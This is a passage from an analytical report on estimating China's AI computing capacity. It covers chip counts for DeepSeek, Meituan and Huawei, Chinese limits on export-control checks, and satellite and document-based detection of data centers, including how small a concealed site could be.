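Reporting since then has clarified Huawei's role in serving and post-training more than its role in pre-training. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a team there had post-trained the full V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Because DeepSeek didn't do this work, it shows what the chips can do but not how DeepSeek made V4. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted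 that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but that this doesn't show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips.

The best evidence on serving comes from DeepSeek. At the start of December it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware. That may no longer be true, though the code doesn't show what share of its output Huawei's chips serve.

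DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to unnamed industry sources cited by a Chinese newspaper, STAR Market Daily. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the plan as a move from serving models on Ascends to full training. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, think that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek has failed once to train a model on Ascends, so the plan is weak evidence of what it will do.

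### Meituan's 50,000 chips

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, has gone further than DeepSeek in claiming independence from Nvidia. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and said it had trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and no Nvidia hardware, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. A year earlier, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Huawei's own disclosed training runs used only several thousand chips each.

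Cunningham checked whether the claim was plausible. LongCat activates about 48 billion parameters per token, and Meituan reported more than 35 trillion training tokens, so the run needed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and suggests the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip.

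At 30% utilization, which Huawei reported for a tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends, the 910B would need about a million chip-days for this work. Allowing for failures and restarts, Cunningham estimates 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. He considers Meituan's account feasible and consistent, although Meituan has not published the actual duration, utilization or failure rate.

The formula also helps with a discrepancy in Meituan's own publications. The English page for *LongCat-2.0* puts pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours", while a later Chinese copy gives millions of accelerator-days, a unit 24 times as large. If the chips were 910Bs, the run would have taken more than 7 million chip-hours even at peak speed, and about 25 million at 30% utilization, so "days" is much more likely to be right.

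This still only checks Meituan's figures against each other. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but outsiders can't verify the number of tokens or chips. If the claim is true, Meituan trained one of the largest Chinese models on 50,000 910Bs, which provide about 17,000 H100e, or 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's domestic chips. Nobody could have learned this from the national total.

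### Counting chips from the work they do

ChinaTalk has also worked in the other direction, using the work that Chinese AI systems do to estimate how many chips they need nationwide. This demand-side estimate came to 2.8 million H100e, the same as the newsletter's supply-side estimate, which counted chips. Different analysts made the two estimates and did not compare results until both had finished.

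| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips needed to serve users if they worked without pause | 237,000 |
| After dividing by 55%, the assumed utilization of serving chips | 431,000 |
| Chips needed for training | 128,000 |
| Smallest stock that could do all this work | 558,000 |
| After dividing by 20%, the assumed share of all chips in use | 2.8 million |

The training figure is based on V3. The analyst multiplied DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours by 1.5 because he thought Chinese developers have reasons to understate their computing. He then estimated a year's training by five major laboratories, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military organizations, and added video, image and driving models. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours. He assumed that training chips run four months a year at 80% utilization, which gives 128,000 H100e.

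The estimate depends most on its last step, the assumed share of China's chips in use at any moment. A 10% share gives a stock of 5.6 million H100e, and a 30% share gives 1.9 million. The analyst chose 20% based on conversations and the range others had proposed. Because the method can give any answer in that range, it would have been consistent with almost any supply-side total that people considered plausible.

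The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of the fleet operating at a given moment, but the 558,000 it divides already includes idle chips. The chips at work would be the 237,000 for serving plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing those 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, which is half the published figure and no longer matches the supply-side estimate.

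Official statistics don't settle the question either. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk cited a Chinese government statement that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, and calculated that this would require 7.3 million H100e. The figure follows from ChinaTalk's assumption that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. But Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly served DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. At that rate, 130,000 to 200,000 Ascends could handle the official total. Much depends on the size of the models and the share of tokens that are prompts, which take less computation to process than answers.

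The two ChinaTalk totals therefore do little to confirm each other. ChinaTalk was confident only that its supply-side figure was right within a factor of ten. More usefully, the demand-side estimate suggests that training may need only about 128,000 H100e, less than 5% of 2.8 million. If that is even roughly right, most of a country's chips are serving users, waiting to be installed or idle.

### What the total leaves out

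Owners can use the same chips for serving instead of training. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek admitted when it released V4-Pro that it lacked the chips to offer the model to most customers. A developer short of chips can train a bigger model by serving fewer people. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that China's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. That is about a thousand times as many as V4-Pro's pre-training needed, but dozens of developers shared those chips and used many of them for serving.

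Chips with different owners are also hard to combine, because a developer would need its rivals' cooperation or a government order. Even then, Cunningham notes, chips from different Chinese manufacturers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makers' chips. Smaller or mixed clusters can still run experiments and serve users, which frees a company's best cluster for its main training run.

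Two countries with the same total computing power can differ greatly in what they can train. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few well-connected data centers. The other has about 7 million chips, mostly weak ones, and its 50,000 best are scattered. The article argues that the second country could not train the next generation of leading models, because weak chips spend too much time waiting for memory and for each other. That seems too strong, given Meituan's LongCat. Meituan appears to have completed a very large run on 50,000 weak chips by designing the model around their limits, although the result performs below the leading models.

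Scher and Thiergart noted that developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. An observer who finds a rival's largest data center therefore also has to count any others that the same owner could link to it.

Even a correct figure for training compute is only a rough guide to a model's quality. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better-connected H100s and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). An estimate of DeepSeek's computing needs based on Llama's hours would have been about eleven times too high. Distillation further weakens the link between compute and quality. Post-training can also improve a model without a new pre-training run. DeepSeek reported that a July update to the small V4 model, with the same architecture and size, beat the preview version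 of the large one on several coding and agent tests.

### Ceilings on the largest run

An upper bound avoids most of these problems. Serving, breakdowns, idle time and divided ownership can only reduce the computing available for one training run, so an observer who ignores them all gets a ceiling. The main danger is missing some of the chips, and using the top of the range for the stock reduces it. For chips inside China, the top of ChinaTalk's range is about 3 million H100e. At V3's utilization over 90 days, that stock could hold at most this many runs at once:

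| Operations in each run | H100e needed | Runs that 3 million H100e could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (about the size of V4-Pro or LongCat) | 3,700 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 37,000 | 80 |
| 10²⁷ | 370,000 | 8 |

The ceiling is not very informative about runs of 10²⁵ operations, which hundreds of organizations could attempt if chips were all that mattered. It is much more informative at 10²⁷, where a single run would need more than a tenth of China's stock, even by the highest estimate. The time limit also matters, since a developer willing to wait a year could do the same work with a quarter of the chips. But few would want to, because their models would be out of date by the end.

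A ceiling on the supply of one kind of chip is also useful. Cunningham estimates that a Chinese developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-class chips for much of a year to develop a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. He puts K3's pre-training at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the 950DT, the version better suited to training, in 2026. Even if developers used all of them for training, that would be enough for only three to six such projects.

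Large purchases and rentals often become public, so analysts can also make a rough count of the organizations able to attempt a run. ByteDance's planned use of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be more than enough for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and Tencent's rental of 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider would be roughly enough. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be enough for 10²⁵ operations in that time, but not 10²⁶. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei accelerators, if they were 910Cs, would take about nine months to reach 10²⁶. Liang's figure covers only Huawei chips, so whether DeepSeek could do it sooner depends largely on how many Nvidia chips it has, including any of the Blackwells that the American official alleged.

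## How does China limit the view, and what does it see of American AI in return?

Chinese developers can choose whether to publish their training figures, and DeepSeek left them out for V4. The Chinese government controls much of the other evidence. It decides whether American officials may visit a Chinese data center, which foreign chips Chinese companies may buy and what those companies may give to foreigners. It can also learn about American AI, because the companies that equip American data centers buy Chinese minerals and parts.

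### Permission to visit

For years, Chinese officials frustrated American attempts to check on exported computers. In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for these checks. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an official American summary of that month's trade talks, presents the agreement as a way to increase high-technology exports to China with safeguards. By October the checks had become more routine, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004).

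The agreement gave China a lot of control over American checks. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* reports that in 2023 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that checks in China needed Chinese approval and had to take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, American officers had up to five years. The agreement also allowed only one full-time American export control officer in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. AI chips run for years, so under these terms a buyer could keep its H200s in place for six months and then move them with little risk of an American visit.

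Since December 2024, the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) has also required Chinese companies to tell the ministry immediately when a foreign government requests a visit, and has barred them from agreeing without the ministry's consent. The ministry can fine a company that agrees without consent up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), or up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) in serious cases. The larger fine is roughly the price of one AI server, which would hardly deter a big cloud company, but in the worst cases the ministry can also order a company to suspend operations.

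If a Chinese buyer refuses a visit, BIS may put it on the Unverified List and later the Entity List. If it accepts without permission, its own government can punish it. Only the ministry can resolve this conflict, and it has done so under pressure. BIS introduced its 60-day threat in October 2022, and American officials had completed more than 130 visits by the end of January 2024, according to Caixin's *U.S. Commerce Department Verifies More Chinese Trade Entities After Policy Shift* (2024).

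The ministry can also learn about a purchase before the goods leave the United States. The U.S. Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that American license applications for controlled goods worth more than $50,000 often need a statement from the ministry about the Chinese buyer. Under the Chinese regulation, a buyer that applies for this kind of document must accept the ministry's inspections. Beijing can therefore inspect the buyer directly, while BIS has the statement and must ask before it visits.

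### What companies may hand over

China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. BIS both issues export licenses and enforces export law, so a Chinese cloud company that sent it server logs without approval could be breaking Chinese law. Private auditors face limits too. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises foreign companies to consider whether the supply-chain data they collect in China might include state secrets or other protected information.

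The American conditions on H200 sales require this kind of sensitive information, including a list of the buyer's remote users. A Chinese cloud company might reasonably hesitate to supply that list even if it had nothing to hide.

In April 2026 the State Council added rules on the security of industrial and supply chains. According to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026), their official purpose is to prevent risks and make supply chains more resilient. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* describes a shift from ordinary economic policy to national security. Another law firm, Sidley, identifies gathering information inside China and sending supply-chain data abroad as areas of concern for foreign companies.

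*China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations* (Huld, 2026) reports that foreign companies worried the rules could be applied to people who investigate Chinese supply chains. Huld wrote less than two weeks after the rules took effect, so this was a fear about how officials might apply them, not a report of cases. The fear matters for export controls because an American exporter has to do this kind of investigation to learn who owns a Chinese reseller and where the reseller's goods go.

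China has given way on disclosure when its companies would otherwise have lost access to American markets. For more than a decade it kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. It agreed to inspections in August 2022, after Congress passed a law that could have forced those companies off American stock exchanges.

### The H20 and the question of tracking

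On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and provide documents. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It said it was acting to protect Chinese users' data.

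Nvidia denied this, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*).

Software can estimate where a modern AI chip is, but the regulator did not show that Nvidia had hidden such a system, or a way to shut the chip down, in the H20. Chinese suspicion had some basis. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch diversion. Those trackers were separate devices packed with the goods, not part of the chips.

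### Fewer foreign chips to count

Over the following months, Beijing moved from questions to restrictions. According to press reports, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the internet regulator told large firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Customs officers stepped up inspections of Nvidia shipments in October. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centers less than 30% complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, and that officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

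China treated the H200 similarly. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported that in January 2026 China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But in July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing had deliberately restricted purchases and was only then preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers. Those companies would have to explain why they needed an H200 instead of a Chinese chip.

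By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, The Standard reported, citing the Financial Times. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside mainland China and told them they could use them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. An analyst who relied on mainland import records would miss those chips. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, according to Goel (2026).

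In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. At about $23,000 each, the price in the Hao Global case, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. She also said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American approvals were therefore a poor guide to deliveries, partly because the Chinese government was also deciding how many chips could arrive.

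### Did the tracking proposals drive buyers away?

The proposals gave Beijing an argument, since the regulator cited them in its statement. There is much less evidence that they made buyers avoid Nvidia for fear of being tracked. Chinese companies asked for American licenses covering 3.4 million chips, and smugglers have found customers for Nvidia's Blackwells.

Beijing's decisions fit a policy of building up domestic chipmakers better than a fear of tracking. Officials also held back purchases of the H200, which Nvidia's location software reportedly did not cover. When they relented, they asked buyers about Chinese alternatives. Moving chips to Hong Kong would protect the mainland market for companies such as Huawei, but it wouldn't make the chips harder to track or shut down.

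National pride may also have played a part. In July 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration wanted China to be "addicted" to American technology. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports the remark alongside the summons. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials had found Lutnick's comments insulting and had pressed companies to avoid the H20 partly because of them.

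Security concerns may still have mattered for state-funded data centers, where a remote shutdown could disrupt public services. But these are also the easiest buyers for the government to reserve for domestic suppliers, so the restriction fits either motive.

Mandatory tracking could have a stronger effect than the proposals did. It would reveal little about a company that uses its chips where it said it would. Buyers who planned to move or resell the chips would have the most to lose, and tracking is partly meant to drive them away.

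### What China's export forms collect

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for products such as hard drives, cooling fans and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. China Services Info quotes a Chinese trade researcher who says the controls prevent misuse and do not target any country.

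To get a license, a Chinese exporter has to provide information about its foreign customer. According to Datamar News' *China Demands Sensitive Information in Exchange for Rare Earth Exports, Companies Warn*, this includes details of the customer's operations, workforce and production processes. The news report *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* describes more detailed demands. The right-hand column below is an inference about a customer that supplies the AI industry.

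| What an applicant may have to provide | What Beijing could learn about an AI supplier |
|---|---|
| Photos showing where the mineral is in the product | Which parts would be hard to make without China |
| Manufacturing diagrams | How the company makes the product |
| Customer details | Who is buying equipment for chip factories or data centers |
| Output for the past three years and forecasts for the next three | How fast the company expects to grow |

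The regulation also requires exporters to report shipping, arrival, installation and use, and it lets the ministry put a foreign customer on a watch list if the customer doesn't cooperate with checks. The American system has close equivalents, but BIS rarely gets factory diagrams from Chinese companies. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, adds that officials decide how much each company receives and no longer tolerate stockpiling. A customer therefore has to keep supplying information to keep receiving material.

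Western companies complained that the ministry was asking for confidential client lists and that their trade secrets could leak, according to ANI's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern*. Chinese exporters depend on European customers for accurate details of end use (Taylor Wessing, a law firm, 2026). Complaints from these exporters nearly doubled in early 2026, and officials gave vague, formulaic replies to questions about whether a product needed a license, according to Inside Retail's *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026). If exporters can't tell which goods need a license, the ministry's files probably have gaps.

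These files would be a poor way to count American AI chips. Most rare-earth magnets go into cars, motors and other products unrelated to AI, and a hard-drive maker can't say which of its drives will store training data. In October 2025 China issued a rule that dealt more directly with AI, requiring case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. Beijing suspended the rule for a year that November, so it can't have produced many files in that time.

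### Orders for American data centers

Chinese companies that make parts for data centers have more direct evidence. They supply electrical equipment, circuit boards for AI servers, and optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fiber. Buyers need these modules at about the same time as chips, so orders show how fast construction is going.

Suppose a manufacturer gets an order for 1 million modules. If the network uses 2.5 modules per AI chip, the order would connect about 400,000 chips, but at 1.5 modules per chip it would connect about 670,000. The manufacturer may know enough about the network to choose between these figures, and its orders cover months that no customer has yet reported to investors. A circuit-board maker needs the board's design before production starts, so it can also learn something about a new server before its launch.

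Zhongji Innolight, one of the largest makers of optical modules, reported revenue of 23.9 billion yuan (about $3.3 billion) for 2024, up from 10.7 billion yuan in 2023. Most of it came from outside mainland China. Its accounts showed that data center construction was speeding up, but not by how much. Innolight's revenue more than doubled, while capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose by a little over half. Customers were moving to faster, more expensive modules, which raised revenue without a matching rise in the number of chips. Innolight also manufactures in Thailand, so Chinese customs records would miss some of its exports.

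Chinese officials can demand far more from these suppliers than their public accounts contain. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to assist with intelligence work, which gives Beijing a legal power over the suppliers that Washington lacks over Chinese cloud companies. But the suppliers don't know what the chips will train, and American cloud companies already publish their capital spending every quarter. So the suppliers' records would add more about timing and network design than about total computing.

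There is no public evidence that Beijing has used license files or component orders to assess American AI. Intelligence agencies would keep such work secret, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that it hasn't happened. The nearest documented case concerns a Chinese optics manufacturer that had allegedly declared lenses containing germanium, a controlled material, as ordinary glass. In June 2026 customs investigators took action against its chairman, and they reportedly reviewed about three years of the company's exports, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026).

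Beijing uses its license system to decide who gets materials, and foreign governments have given it more information in the hope of faster approvals. The German embassy in Beijing supplied a list of priority companies, which helped some of the bigger firms get licenses but also showed the ministry which companies Germany most wanted to protect.

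## What can be seen without any trade?

The United States and China each learn about the other's AI industry partly from the goods they sell it, but either can photograph a data center from orbit, read a published tender, take apart a chip or recruit a spy without selling anything. Satellite images are good for finding large sites and estimating their power use. Documents are better for finding out who owns a site, what it is for and which chips the owner wants. Most of the useful documents about China's sites are Chinese.

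### From rooftop fans to chips

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to get rid of. In modern AI data centers the cooling equipment is so large that it usually sits on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI looks for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination few warehouses or factories have.

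Analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans. Epoch AI has worked out, from the specifications of hundreds of products, how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. It uses this to calculate IT power, the power that goes to the computers, and then the number of chips:

IT power = heat each unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

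The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gives about 212 megawatts.

Few estimates are likely to be that close. The product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had other figures to compare, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those figures. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same figures. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much bigger error.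 When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The second step adds more uncertainty because Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips are inside. It infers them from its estimates of what the owner had recently acquired, which come largely from sales figures. So although the photograph doesn't depend on trade, the chip count partly does.

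Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, so the figure is a poor guide to coverage in China. Analysts can easily miss sites under 100 megawatts. They also struggle with Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Governments can buy other surveys. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

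### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the method to one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers.

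By August 2026 three of the four appeared to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored fringes. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so only a turning fan leaves a fringe.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adjusts for empty server racks, using a reported figure that about 76% of racks in the wider Horinger district are occupied. That reduces the 286 megawatts to about 216, of which 170 are in the three running buildings. Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's sales when each building opened that those three hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

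| Fact | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Number of buildings and cooling units | Satellite images |
| Which buildings are running | Images of vapor and moving fans |
| When the fourth building was finished | A local government announcement from September 2026 |
| Share of racks in use | A reported figure for the district |
| Servers designed for large AI models | Huawei's documents |
| Type of chip | Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales |
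| Speed of each 910C (0.76 H100e) | Huawei's published specifications |

Images alone would leave a wide range of estimates for the campus's computing power. An Nvidia B200 needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the same 170 megawatts could run about 85,000 of them, or more than 200,000 H100e. Huawei owns the campus, so the chips are much more likely to be Ascends, but photographs of the roof couldn't confirm that.

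The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on this. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The three buildings would have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power even if Huawei had filled them with B200s.

Ownership is often less clear. The Chinese company VNET runs a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance." The two campuses together have about 204,000 H100e, or 11% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China at the end of 2025. Most of the country's computing is therefore elsewhere, probably in many smaller sites.

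Satellite images also can't show what a site is for, because the building would look the same whether its chips were training models or serving them. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, about half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to unnamed people familiar with the project, DeepSeek intends to use them to serve its models and has no current plans to train on them.

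Anyone who buys satellite images can see a large data center before it opens, whereas smuggling cases usually reach the public long after the chips are in use. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023, 20 months before the first building started running. Thermal images can help date the opening, because a building full of working chips has to release heat. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can often detect a site starting up days or weeks before any announcement, though it sells thermal images and so has an interest in saying this.

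### The Xinjiang project files

Chinese local governments approve data centers, advertise for suppliers and publish much of the paperwork. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 data centers that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved in the last quarter of 2024. The companies hoped to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The United States had banned sales of both chips to China.

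About 70% of the planned computing was for a single government-backed compound in Yiwu county, near the Gobi Desert. The energy company Nyocor planned to start one project with 250 servers holding about 2,000 chips and rent them to Infinigence AI, according to the news site The Decoder. The files included no explanation of how anyone would get the chips.

These files are strong evidence of what the companies wanted, but only weak evidence that they got it. By June 2025 at least seven projects were under construction or had won contracts to provide AI computing. Local officials were offering free electricity quotas and subsidies, which gave companies a reason to exaggerate their plans. Nvidia said that asking for restricted chips online is not the same as building a working data center.

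American officials doubted that smugglers could supply so many chips, and estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Epoch AI later estimated that about 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, which makes the plan look less far-fetched. The companies may have understood the black market better than the officials did, though the 115,000 chips in their plan would still have been a very large share of it.

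Official figures for finished sites can also be ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reports that Xinjiang already has a center with 24,000 petaflops of computing power, "said to be equivalent to around 12,000 Nvidia H100s." That equivalence is right if the government counted 8-bit operations. If it counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the center is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

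### Tenders, filings and lists of sites

Tenders are more specific than approvals because a supplier has to know what to deliver. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers in December 2025, before any legal H200 sales to China:

- A June tender for a computing hub in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, called for more than 8,000 H200s alongside 4,500 servers with Huawei's 910C.
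- A company owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu province asked for 48 servers holding 384 H200s by the end of the year.
- The Chinese air force's medical university asked for eight H200s to train a large language model.

In another case, a company called Xiaogan Yunqi said in a regulatory filing that it would install 128 H200 servers for the telecoms company China Unicom, at a cost of 307 million yuan (about $43 million). That is about $340,000 per server, close to the price of AI servers in Asian trade data, so the company seems to have budgeted for real machines.

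Papers and staff pages are better evidence of possession, but the numbers Reuters found in them are tiny. A Beijing professor advertised that his laboratory owned eight H200s, and one paper described research that used four.

Tenders can also show what buyers want computing for, which a seller rarely learns. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) describes a 2024 contract for a vocational school in Xinjiang that specified American processors and graphics cards for tracking students' movements and meals. The chips were too weak for export controls to cover them. The Chinese military publishes requests too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has examined thousands from 2023 and 2024 and draws on them in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). Secret projects presumably don't appear among them.

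Chinese chip designers disclose revenue when they sell shares to the public. Moore Threads and MetaX both published prospectuses before listing in Shanghai in December 2025. But Huawei, which makes most of China's AI computing power, is not listed, so it files no prospectus. Chinese developers also need environmental and energy approvals for big construction projects, and these can give a site's expected electricity use. Local governments vary in how much of this they put online.

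*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the nonprofit SCSP, is the broadest attempt to combine such records. Its best-known figure, more than 250 AI data centers finished or under construction by mid-2024, comes from an analyst at an institute affiliated with the Chinese government. Strider itself used open Chinese sources to identify 207, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced.

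Strider and SCSP counted more than 750 exaflops of computing power (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), but this includes the full planned capacity of sites that may take five to ten years to fill. The operating sites account for about 350 exaflops, or roughly 350,000 H100e if the sources used 16-bit speeds, though Strider often couldn't tell which precision they used. Its search also depended on Chinese sources calling a site an "intelligent computing center" or "supercomputing center," so it probably missed private sites that go by other names. A list like this is most useful for finding sites to photograph.

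### Papers, teardowns and spies

Technical papers can contain details that no photograph could show, as DeepSeek's V3 paper did, but the developer decides what to include. Teardowns don't require the maker's cooperation. One found TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei processor, and they can also show how advanced the factory that made a chip was.

Intelligence agencies have better satellites than the commercial ones, can intercept communications and can recruit people inside companies. The public can't measure how well these methods work. The few American estimates that have become public are not encouraging. The estimate of 25,000 smuggled chips was well below what outside researchers later found, and the one for Huawei's 2025 output was about a quarter of outside researchers' figure. Officials may have counted only what they could confirm, or they may have had better figures that they kept secret.

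### Hiding a data center

Nobody tried to hide Horinger. Work on international AI agreements deals with the harder case, a government that wants to conceal a site from inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked at how small a data center has to be before it blends in with ordinary buildings:

| H100e | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
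| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-meter container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The sample was small, and none of the owners seems to have been hiding anything. They conclude that a determined government might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult.

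These figures depend on the type of chip. Less efficient chips make a secret site easier to find because they use more power for the same computing. Horinger needs about 2.1 megawatts for every 1,000 H100e, twice what the table assumes. At that rate, a hidden center with Ascends would reach 10 megawatts at about 4,800 H100e, while one with smuggled B200s could have about 12,500 H100e at the same power.

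Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on what an agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the utilization DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 H100e could reach that limit in less than four days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, and a hidden site with 100,000 H100e would need about 11 months to reach it.

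A government has several ways to hide such a site, and each leaves something visible.

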